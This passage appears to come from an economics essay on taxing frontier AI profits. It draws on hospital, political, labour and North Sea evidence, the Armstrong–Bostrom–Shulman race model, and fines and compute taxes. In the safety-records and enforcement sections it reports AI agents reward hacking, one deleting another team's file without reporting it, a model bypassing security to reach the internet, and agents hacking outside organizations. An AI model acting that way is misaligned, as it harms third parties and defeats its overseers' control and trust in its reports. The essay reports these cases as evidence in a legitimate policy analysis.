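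Over longer periods, the effect of taxes on hospital ownership is hard to see. The top federal tax rate on corporate profits fell from 52% in 1960 to 35% in 2000, which should have favored commercial hospitals. Yet nonprofits kept about 70% of hospital beds throughout, according to the economist Guy David. Commercial hospitals doubled their share from 6% to 12% between 1971 and 1992, but they gained it from public hospitals, while the nonprofit share went from 63% to 64%. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, began in 1966 and changed hospitals' finances so much that it could have hidden a moderate tax effect.

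Those ownership figures come from *Ownership Form and Trapped Capital in the Hospital Industry* (2003). In it, Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan tested more directly which hospitals leave when returns fall. They measured changes in demand by the change in the number of elderly residents in each zip code between 1985 and 1994. A hospital that loses patients earns less on its investment, much as it would under a higher tax. Where demand fell, commercial hospitals cut capacity most readily and secular nonprofits least, with public and religious hospitals in between.

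The religious hospitals arguably had a clearer mission than the secular nonprofits, yet they were quicker to shrink, which suggests that a stronger mission does not always make an organization more likely to stay. Hansmann and colleagues had expected this, because a church has other uses for its money and some power to move it. Similarly, a foundation that funds AI to cure diseases might move its money to laboratories or vaccines if they became a better use of it, an alternative that a founder whose mission is to build AI does not have.

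Nonprofits are also slow to grow. Hansmann's 1996 survey of the evidence found that when demand rises quickly, commercial providers expand first, partly because nonprofits can't sell shares. Growing at 3% a year, the nonprofit in Hansmann's example would need more than 23 years to double. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in one quarter of 2026.

### Politicians, public servants and health workers

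In politics, as at the AI frontier, people give up a lot to compete for a prize that consists largely of influence. Hall argues in *Who Wants to Run* (2019) that serving in the U.S. Congress has become less attractive and running for it more burdensome, and that this has discouraged moderates more than people with extreme views.

For example, suppose a candidate is sure to win, but the effort and lost privacy of running are as bad as losing $300,000. A moderate values the job itself at $250,000 and the chance to influence policy at $100,000, so the moderate runs. An extremist values the job equally but the influence at $300,000, so the extremist runs too. If the job becomes worth $100,000 less to both, the total value of winning falls to $250,000 for the moderate, who stays out, and to $450,000 for the extremist, who still runs.

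The difference arises partly because an extremist has more to lose if the opponent takes the seat than a centrist, who can tolerate a win by either side. In an AI race, a founder who thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster has a similar reason to accept lower profits.

Hall has strong evidence that who runs for office affects how polarized Congress becomes. In an interview with Sides (2019), Hall said that even if voters had chosen the most moderate candidate in every House election since 1980, Congress would still have become much more polarized, because most of the polarization was "already baked into the set of people who run".

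It is harder to show that lower rewards caused the change. Congress kept its members' salary at $174,000 from 2009 to 2025 while prices rose by about half, but polarization began growing long before 2009. Fundraising, media scrutiny and the parties also changed. Hall told Stanford's business school that the main problem was a failure to make people want to become legislators. In an article for SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, he proposed making the job more appealing to moderates. A higher salary would be only one way to do that.

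Experiments with public-sector jobs can isolate the effect of rewards because the employer can vary them at random. If lower rewards select for commitment, higher rewards should attract less committed applicants. Three well-known experiments tested this prediction, and their results differ.

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) studied a Mexican government recruitment drive that advertised a monthly salary of 5,000 pesos in some places and 3,750 in others, chosen at random. Tests of ability, personality and motivation showed that the higher salary attracted applicants who were more able and at least as inclined toward public service. It also made candidates more likely to accept an offer. The researchers estimated that a 1% change in pay alters the number of people willing to do the job by about 2%. These results suggest that a pay cut would make recruitment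 considerably harder without producing a more devoted staff.

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found the opposite in Uganda. The nonprofit BRAC was recruiting women to promote health in their villages, a new job with uncertain earnings. Deserranno varied the earnings figure that recruiters mentioned but kept the job the same. According to a summary of the paper from BRAC's university, the experiment covered 315 groups, and the higher figures attracted 36% more applicants. But they discouraged the most socially motivated women, who tended to stay longer and perform better.

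Deserranno's explanation is that women took high earnings as a sign that the work did less for the community. This differs from the entry rule, in which money doesn't affect the value of the mission. A profit tax could also change how engineers see their work, but it's hard to predict in which direction. Some might think better of an industry that shared its profits with the public, while others might conclude that the government regarded their work as harmful.

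*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) helps to explain the disagreement. It reports an experiment built into a national recruitment drive for health workers in Zambia. Posters emphasized career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. The career posters attracted applicants who were less socially motivated on average, but the difference existed only among the less talented applicants. The additional people hired because of the career posters were more talented and just as socially motivated. They also did better work, and child malnutrition in the areas they served was 25% lower.

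An employer's hiring standards can therefore matter as much as the pay it offers. Less committed applicants will get jobs at an employer that hires almost everyone, but may not at one that hires only the best. Frontier developers are extremely selective, so the Zambian result is probably the best guide to their hiring. It suggests that if a tax reduced the value of employees' shares, developers would lose talented people and the remaining staff would be no more idealistic.

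However, all three experiments concern modest salaried jobs, and they measure a wish to help others, only one of the motives that make up N. None covered founders risking billions of dollars, or people who wanted power or had a political program. Their effects on the mix of motives ranged from none in Mexico to a clear shift in Uganda. The career model of Lockwood and colleagues also implied that income taxes move few people between professions.

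### A profit tax on North Sea oil and gas

In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices, the British government introduced the Energy Profits Levy, an extra 25% tax on the profits of North Sea oil and gas producers. It raised the levy to 35% in 2023 and 38% in November 2024. Producers already paid two other taxes on the same profits, at a combined rate of 40%, so the total rate reached 78%, the same as in Norway.

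Several large companies have since left or reduced their involvement. The American producer Apache said in 2024 that it would stop production by the end of 2029, and blamed the levy. Shell and Equinor combined their British oil and gas businesses into one company, Adura. In July 2026, BP began looking for a buyer for its North Sea business, which has five production hubs and 1,100 employees, according to Young's *BP puts North Sea business up for sale after 60 years* (2026). Offshore Engineer's *EnQuest Sells NEO NEXT+ in UK North Sea Retreat* (2026) reported that EnQuest agreed in November to sell its British oil and gas production business to NEO NEXT+ for up to $960 million.

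The levy was only one of the reasons for these sales, and some would probably have happened without it. The North Sea is an old oil region with shrinking reserves and platforms that are expensive to dismantle. Swagath (2026) notes in *BP launches potential sale process for North Sea portfolio* that BP had been reviewing all of its businesses. BP's chief executive said that the North Sea business would be "better positioned" within another company, according to McElroy (2026) in *BP puts North Sea business up for sale*.

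The buyers are as commercial as the sellers. NEO NEXT+ belongs to the oil companies TotalEnergies and Repsol and the private equity firm HitecVision. Another active buyer, Serica Energy, is listed on the London stock exchange. Offshore Engineer's *Serica Closes North Sea Asset Acquisition from ONE-Dyas* (2026) reports that in June Serica completed its purchase of small stakes in two oil fields, Catcher and Golden Eagle, from the Dutch company ONE-Dyas. Offshore Engineer's *Serica Expands North Sea Oil and Gas Portfolio with Spirit Energy's Assets* (2026) describes a larger purchase, of fields in the southern North Sea. There is no sign that any of these buyers would accept lower profits out of devotion to oil.

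Owners differ more clearly in how much tax they pay. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's official forecaster, warned in November that mergers between North Sea producers were reducing tax revenue by at least £1.3 billion, according to Money.pl's *Wielka Brytania ma problem* (2026). A merger can do this by letting one company's past losses offset another's profits.

If a field makes £100 million in profit, an owner with no past losses pays £78 million in tax and keeps £22 million. An owner with large losses from before 2022 can deduct them when calculating the two older taxes but not the levy, so it pays £38 million and keeps £62 million. The field is worth almost three times as much to the second owner, so both gain if the first sells it to the second for a price between £22 million and £62 million.

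The second owner would have the same £40 million advantage without the levy, because the first owner would keep £60 million and the second £100 million. But the levy reduced what the first owner could earn by staying, from £60 million to £22 million. A global company with better projects elsewhere then has less reason to keep its managers and engineers in the North Sea.

Buyers can also be paying partly for a company's past losses. EnQuest had built up large losses and used to present them as an advantage when it bought fields. NEO NEXT+ probably gains some of those losses, along with the oil, by acquiring EnQuest's British business.

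The North Sea thus offers little evidence that a high profit tax favors ideologically driven companies, but such evidence could hardly have appeared, because no mission-driven oil companies were waiting to take over. It does show that when a tax makes an industry less attractive, ownership can move to companies better placed to bear the tax. The AI equivalent would be the sale of an AI developer to Alphabet or Meta, which can deduct AI spending from other profits. American limits on using a purchased company's past losses would make such a sale less valuable than a British one.

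Norway's experience with the same 78% rate suggests that tax design matters. Norway refunds much of a producer's losses and attracted new companies to its fields, while Britain's levy gives no refunds and changed three times in under three years. Norway also has more oil left to find, so the tax rules explain only part of the difference.

### How closely these cases resemble frontier AI

The cases that provide the best evidence about motives are the least like frontier AI, and in the most similar industry, almost everyone has the same motive.

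| Case | Cost of taking part | Competitors | Need for outside investors | Differences in motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory contests | Up to $2 a round | Two or four | None | Large |
| California wineries | Moderate | Hundreds | Low | Large |
| Hospitals | $100 million in Hansmann's example | A few in each area | High for commercial ones, low for nonprofits | Moderate |
| Running for Congress | High for an individual | A few for each seat | High, but donors expect no profit | Large |
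| Public-sector jobs | Low | Many | None | Large |
| North Sea oil and gas | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Dozens, and falling | High | Small |
| Frontier AI | Tens of billions of dollars | About half a dozen | High, except for those with rich parents or owners | Probably large |

Hospitals are the most useful comparison because they are expensive to run, have few nearby competitors, and differ in their motives and access to money. When returns fell, commercial hospitals left sooner than nonprofits, as the selection argument predicts. Nonprofits stayed by relying on assets they already owned, and they could not expand quickly.

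A nonprofit hospital can fall behind and still treat patients for decades. A frontier AI developer that stops raising money can also survive, but it soon falls behind the frontier because its rivals train larger models. Under a profit tax, mission-driven developers might therefore stay in the AI industry but not at the frontier, unless they had enough money of their own to keep up.

Congress is the most worrying comparison, because its candidates compete for power and their donors don't expect a financial return. If frontier developers could raise enough money from donors like these, the need for profit would no longer limit who could race. So far, even the wealthiest donors have given far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing.

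These cases are better evidence for the direction of the selection effect than for its size. People do give up money for nonfinancial rewards, and those who want such rewards tend to stay longer when returns fall. But most of the measured shifts are modest, and in costly industries they depend heavily on who already has capital and who can deduct losses. The more likely early effects of a moderate tax on AI profits are that developers lose some talented staff and independent developers sell to larger companies.

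## Whether mission-driven developers race harder and take more risks

Some supporters of a heavy profit tax expect it to leave safer developers at the frontier. They blame the race mainly on profit, because companies rush to win customers before their rivals do and investors reward them for speed. They expect that without those incentives, the people still building AI would care more about safety and find it easier to agree on limits. They accept that other pressures would remain, such as researchers' wish to publish a breakthrough first, but think these would be much weaker. They would also spend some of the tax revenue on safety research, since many safety researchers work for companies that the tax would shrink.

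Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute. Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, agrees on this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash as a recipe for the worst outcomes.

A mission can make a company hurry, as profit can, depending on how much the company minds losing to a rival. A tax on profit may therefore do less to slow development than it would if profit were the only motive.

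### How enmity affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

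Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, so that each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But it also runs a little more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so every team chooses

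s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the right-hand side is 1 or more. Extra rivals and extra enmity both reduce safety. A larger µ increases it, because skill then decides more of the race and skipping precautions gains a team less.

The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, the value at which dropping every precaution is worth as much as the largest possible difference in capability.

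| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind can't be careful without risking its lead. Frontier developers are probably closest to this case, since they can test one another's products, although they keep their newest models to themselves.

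A profit tax that drove out some developers would make the race safer by leaving fewer teams, but more dangerous if the remaining teams had more enmity toward each other. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the number of teams and their enmity affect the risk only through their product. If a tax turned a field of four teams with an enmity of 0.5 into two teams with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would therefore stay at 50%. If everyone knew everyone's capability, it would rise from 61% to 67%. If the tax removed two of the four teams and left enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall to zero when nobody knew anyone's capability and to 42% when everyone did.

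The model leaves out spending, so it covers how much risk teams accept but not how much they invest. It also assumes that every team has the same level of enmity, which is unlikely to be true of real developers.

### Wanting to win and wanting AI to go well

A simpler example shows how motives affect the danger a developer will accept. Suppose two developers are level, and one could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70% by skipping some safety tests. If it skips them and wins, its AI has an added chance, d, of causing a disaster. Its rival takes every precaution. The developer expects 0.5 + 0.5(1 − e) if it runs the tests and 0.7(1 − d) + 0.3(1 − e) if it doesn't, so it skips them when

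d < (0.2 / 0.7) × e

The developer accepts up to a 28.6% added chance of disaster if its enmity is 1, and up to 5.7% if its enmity is 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmities above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. Under the same formula, a developer with an enmity of 1.5 would accept up to a 43% added chance.

A profit-seeking developer can have enmity too, because it misses out on profit when a rival wins. The profit-seeking developers in the four-developer race would make $100 billion by winning. Suppose their owners also value living in a world with safe AI at $100 billion, whoever builds it, and value a disaster at zero. Their own victory is then worth $200 billion and a rival's is worth $100 billion, so they lose half the value if a rival wins, which is an enmity of 0.5. A 50% tax reduces the value of their own victory to $150 billion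 and their enmity to about 0.33. The most danger they would accept falls from 14.3% to 9.5%.

The mission-driven developers would make $40 billion and value the success of their mission at another $60 billion. If the mission is to hold power or to be first, they also lose that $60 billion of value when a rival wins, and their enmity also starts at 0.5. If the mission is to cure a disease, a rival's safe AI could cure it for them. They would then lose only the profit, which is a fifth of the total, so their enmity would be 0.2.

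| What the developer wants | Most danger accepted, no tax | 50% tax | 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 14.3% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Power or prestige, plus some money | 14.3% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| A result that anyone could achieve, plus some money | 5.7% | 3.2% | 0% |

The tax makes every developer in the table more careful, since even the mission-driven ones have some money at stake. But if it also drives out the profit-seeking developers, the effect on safety depends heavily on which mission-driven developers remain. Developers who want power are focused on winning and would accept more danger than the taxed profit-seekers, while developers who want a cure need AI to go well and would accept much less.

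The entry rule gives a reason to expect the first kind to outnumber the second. N includes only what a developer gains by winning itself. A developer that would be just as happy to see a rival cure the disease has an N close to zero, and a one-in-four chance of $40 billion isn't worth the $20 billion cost of competing. Even without a tax, the mission-driven developers who stay in the race tend to be those who care who wins. A tax strengthens this tendency by reducing the money that might have kept the others in.

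A developer that only wants AI to go well may still stay at the frontier because it distrusts its rivals, and distrust can lead to the same behavior as enmity. Suppose a developer with zero enmity believes that its rival's AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If it runs all its own tests, it expects a 15% chance of disaster overall, because the rival wins half the time. If skipping the tests raised its chance of winning to 70%, it could accept up to an 8.6% chance of disaster from its own AI without raising the overall chance above 15%.

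That would be a sensible decision if the developer were right about its rival. But if the rival is just as careful and holds the same low opinion of the first developer, both skip the tests, neither gains an advantage, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to as much as 8.6%. Two well-meaning developers can end up in a dangerous race because each overestimates how careless the other is.

Amodei's reasons for building AI include enmity and distrust. The September essay argues that if Anthropic and others like it did not build the technology, they might leave it to authoritarian powers. This is a reason to mind a particular rival's victory even if its AI is safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that AI's risks depend heavily on how its builders train, test and restrain it. A founder who believes this, and who thinks other builders are less careful, has a reason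 to stay ahead.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A developer would need an enmity of at least 0.35 to add a 10% risk of that outcome in order to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and at least 0.88 to add a 25% risk. Applying these figures to Amodei is unfair, however, because his estimate covers AI as a whole, and Anthropic's founders may think that most of the danger would exist without them.

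Amodei's argument also suggests that enmity varies from one rival to another, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues mention but leave out of their calculations. Anthropic might be willing to lose to another American company but not to one under an authoritarian government. If so, a tax that drove out American competitors would do little to make Anthropic race less hard as long as the foreign ones remained.

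### What developers have said and done

OpenAI's early history suggests that people with similar missions can distrust one another enough to become competitors. Sam Altman, its chief executive, testified in 2026 that its founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", whatever that person's intentions (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). He also described concerns about attempts by Elon Musk, another co-founder, to gain more control. Musk stopped funding OpenAI, started xAI as a competitor in 2023, and later accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's promise to remain a nonprofit.

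Altman's account helped OpenAI in court, where its lawyers argued that Musk had sued because he couldn't control the company. Musk said he had sued because Altman and others had stolen a charity. The court dismissed the case because Musk had sued too late, so it never decided which account of the founders' motives was right. On either account, a quarrel over who could be trusted with the mission helped produce an extra frontier developer. In the race model with an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%.

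During 2026, the leading developers began to say that the race was moving too fast. In a June passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

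A conditional offer like this one is weak evidence of a developer's motives, because even bitter rivals gain from a joint slowdown. When two teams have an enmity of 1 and neither knows its own or the other's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and expects a value of 0.25. If both could commit to complete safety, each would expect 0.5. But a team that then secretly lowered its safety level from 1 to 0.82 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 67% and its expected value from 0.5 to 0.54.

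With an enmity of 0.5, neither team would gain by cheating. This supports the hope that developers without a profit motive would find it easier to cooperate, but only if the tax leaves developers with low enmity. Developers that hate to lose would need inspectors they couldn't deceive.

Many employees of frontier developers describe their employers as caught in this kind of trap. In July, 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. If the signatories are right, their companies' missions have not been enough to overcome that pressure.

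Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for the slowdown, was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Whatever its motives, a leading developer can benefit from a pause that keeps it ahead.

Actions that cost money are better evidence. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. On November 30, Amodei said that Anthropic had put off the first main stage of building its next model, called pre-training, until at least January. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Amodei said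 that no security incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

These delays suggest that the people in charge care about something besides immediate profit, although a purely commercial company might also stop after a serious security failure to protect its reputation. The delays are less clear as evidence of low enmity, because a large lead can also make a team more cautious. In the race model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 therefore chooses the same safety level, 0.6, as a team with a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 1. Anthropic may have slowed down because it cares less than others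 about winning, or because it felt safely ahead. It could also afford the delay, since its share sale had closed ten days earlier.

A longer delay while a rival overtook the developer would be much stronger evidence, but no developer has yet had to make that choice publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify. He also thought developers still had to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

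A developer can also sacrifice income for its mission without racing less. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, as Nolan describes. The refusal put revenue at risk, but it limited how customers could use existing models, not how quickly Anthropic built new ones.

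### Comparing developers' safety records

If missions make developers more careful, those with the strongest missions should have the best safety records. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives this some support. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine developers from A to F on 37 measures. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have a public mission in their legal structure, came first and second. Even so, neither scored above a D+ for its preparations to prevent existential disaster, a danger both companies warn about.

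The reward hacking test in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, by the security start-up Gray Swan, measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 such scenarios, with five attempts at each variant. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

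| Developer | Safety index score | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic and OpenAI do better than xAI on both measures. But the cheating rates for Google DeepMind's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider gap than that between OpenAI and xAI. Google DeepMind had the same owners and mission when it built all three, so something other than motive must explain much of the variation. Model size, training methods and model age are all plausible explanations.

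The ranking also depends on the test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in cybersecurity exercises earlier in the year. Anthropic's models cheated less there, with The Decoder reporting rates of 7.8% to 9.1% for two of them and 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models. These were older models working on different tasks. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

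The safety index has a different weakness. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform, because they also cover governance, transparency and written policies. A developer whose founders share the Future of Life Institute's worries will probably publish more of what the institute's experts look for. The institute warns that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct.

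It is also hard to say which developers count as mission-driven. Musk can run xAI without much regard for profit, and Liang Wenfeng has similar freedom at DeepSeek, which scored 0.47. If either uses that freedom to pursue a mission, the mission-driven group includes some of the worst scores as well as the best. Mistral, a French company that depends on investors, came last with 0.33.

A tax may select developers by their access to money more than by their motives. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, which can all draw on a rich parent company or owner, average 1.1 on the index. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have relied much more on outside investors, average 2.5. A tax that cut off investors' money before their latest funding rounds would have put the most pressure on these two, which have the best scores. Including Mistral among the developers that rely on investors lowers their average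 to 1.8, so a single company can change the result substantially.

With so few developers, even a perfect pattern would be weak evidence. If three of six were mission-driven, they would take the top three places by chance one time in 20. The real pattern is far from perfect, and anyone sorting the companies by motive already knows how they scored. The top three in the index are also among the most advanced developers, and in the race model a leader can be more cautious than the teams behind it.

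Changes within each company may be more informative, because its founders and mission stay much the same from year to year. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C and xAI from a D to an F, while Meta rose from a D to a D+ and Anthropic stayed at C+. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. The Future of Life Institute says some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

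These four companies have very different missions, owners and sources of money, yet all of them loosened their promises as competition increased. Their later delays, which came after the index's evidence ends on June 3, show that companies can also move in the other direction. Still, having a mission did not protect those promises from competitive pressure. A tax that left two or three evenly matched developers at the frontier would leave much of that pressure in place, even if all of them sincerely wanted AI to go well.

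## Whether mission-driven developers respond less to taxes, fines and liability

Governments usually punish companies financially, so a tax that left mission-driven developers leading the frontier might make later fines and lawsuits less effective, even if those developers race no harder than commercial ones. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe a milder version of this problem that applies to any company. A firm may treat a tax as a fee and continue the taxed activity as long as it remains profitable. A mission-driven developer might continue for longer because it also values non-financial rewards.

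### Fines and damages

Suppose a developer could raise its chance of winning by five percentage points by skipping a safety test. The expected fine for skipping it is $3.5 billion, allowing for the chance that nobody notices. For a profit-seeking developer that would make $100 billion by winning, the extra chance is worth $5 billion without a tax, so it skips the test. A 50% profit tax halves that gain to $2.5 billion, but the fine still costs $3.5 billion because the developer can't deduct it, so the developer runs the test.

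A mission-driven developer that would make $40 billion, and values winning at another $60 billion, also gains $5 billion by skipping the test when there is no tax. At a 50% tax rate it gains $4 billion, so it still skips the test. The rate would have to exceed 75% for the fine to deter this developer, compared with 30% for the profit-seeking one.

These figures only partly support the worry. With no tax, a regulator needs an expected fine of more than $5 billion to deter either developer. With a 50% tax, it needs more than $2.5 billion for the profit-seeking developer and more than $4 billion for the mission-driven one. Even if the tax drove out every commercial developer, the regulator could deter the remaining developers with a smaller fine than it needed without the tax, unless they valued winning much more than those that left.

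The US regulation *Denial of deduction for certain fines, penalties, and other amounts* (eCFR) already bars companies from deducting fines from their taxable income, including fines paid to foreign governments. It covers the existing income tax, so a separate tax on AI profits would need its own rule against deducting fines.

Businesses can fully deduct most judgments and settlements, according to NCBarBlog's *Disallowance of Deduction of Fines and Penalties Versus Restitution*. The ban on deducting fines and penalties doesn't apply to lawsuits between private parties. It also exempts restitution paid in government cases, provided the court order or settlement identifies the payment as restitution.

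Suppose that skipping the test leads to $6 billion in expected damages instead of a fine. Without a tax, both developers run the test. With a 50% tax, the deduction reduces the cost of the damages to $3 billion, and the mission-driven developer skips the test.

| Developer and tax rate | Gain from skipping the test ($bn) | Cost of a $3.5bn fine ($bn) | Cost of $6bn in damages ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
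| Profit-seeking, no tax | 5.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Profit-seeking, 50% tax | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Mission-driven, no tax | 5.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Mission-driven, 50% tax | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Once the tax passes 25%, the threat of a lawsuit no longer deters the mission-driven developer. The government pays part of the damages through the deduction but takes no share of the non-monetary prize, just as it does when it refunds the developer's losses. Poor loss offset would help restore the deterrent. If the developer could recover only half the value of the deduction, the damages would cost it $4.5 billion and it would run the test. Lawmakers could get the same result more directly by making damages nondeductible under an AI profit tax.

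Current American fines are too small to show whether mission-driven developers respond less to penalties, because a company that cared only about profit could ignore them as easily as an ideologically driven one. California can fine a frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine one up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes.

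European fines can be much larger. Since August 2, the European Union has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in every quarter of the year, 3% would be about $2 billion. In the safety test example, a $2 billion fine that was certain to be imposed would deter the profit-seeking developer from skipping the test once the profit tax passed 60%. It would not deter the mission-driven developer at any tax rate, because the non-monetary prize alone makes skipping the test worth $3 billion to that developer.

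The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It's unclear whether the law covers models that escape while a developer is testing them, so the largest fines may not apply to some of the most worrying failures.

### When money is short

The calculations above assume that a developer loses exactly one dollar's worth of what it wants for each dollar it pays in fines. The loss is larger for a developer that has already spent everything it can raise, because the money would have bought computing power.

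Suppose an extra $1 billion of computing power would raise a mission-driven developer's chance of winning by two percentage points. If skipping a safety test raised that chance by five points but brought an expected fine of $3.5 billion, the fine would lower it by seven. The developer would run the test however badly it wanted to win, because skipping it would make winning less likely. The fine must arrive during the race, though, since a penalty imposed years later might not reduce the developer's chance of winning at all.

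A developer with plenty of money would already have bought computing power until another $1 billion of it was worth no more than it cost. It would therefore lose only the $3.5 billion, and it would skip the test if it valued the extra chance of winning at $4 billion.

Taxes on computing power also affect developers with limited budgets, whatever their motives. A developer that spends its whole budget on computing power can buy only half as much when the price doubles. In Naudé and Dimitri's race model, doubling the price has the same effect on teams without outside money as a 50% tax on the prize, and it is more effective than the tax for teams with outside money.

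| Team, racing alone | Change in investment, 50% tax on the prize | Change in investment, price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Wants profit | −44% | −44% |
| Wants to win, must break even | −56% | −56% |
| Wants to win, has outside money of 0.5 | −32% | −52% |
| Wants to win, has only outside money | 0% | −50% |

The main exception is a developer whose owner can increase its budget. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk control their companies firmly enough to double their spending if the price of computing doubled. Developers could also find methods that use less computing power, or move their computing to a country that doesn't tax it.

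Buying less computing power does not necessarily make AI safer. A developer that devotes 80% of its computing power to capabilities and 20% to safety could respond to a 25% price increase by dropping all its safety work and keeping its capabilities work unchanged.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied this choice in a model in which developers divide their computing power between performance and safety. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

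s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

Here X is the computing power the developer uses for safety, and p is its AI's performance, which grows with the computing power used for performance, raised to the exponent β. A is a constant, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If the developers are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds of avoiding disaster are 4 to 1, an 80% chance. The price then doubles, and the developer halves the computing power it uses for each purpose. If θ is 1.5, the chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 83%, because a less capable AI is easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to about 77%, because the loss of safety work matters more than the drop in capability.

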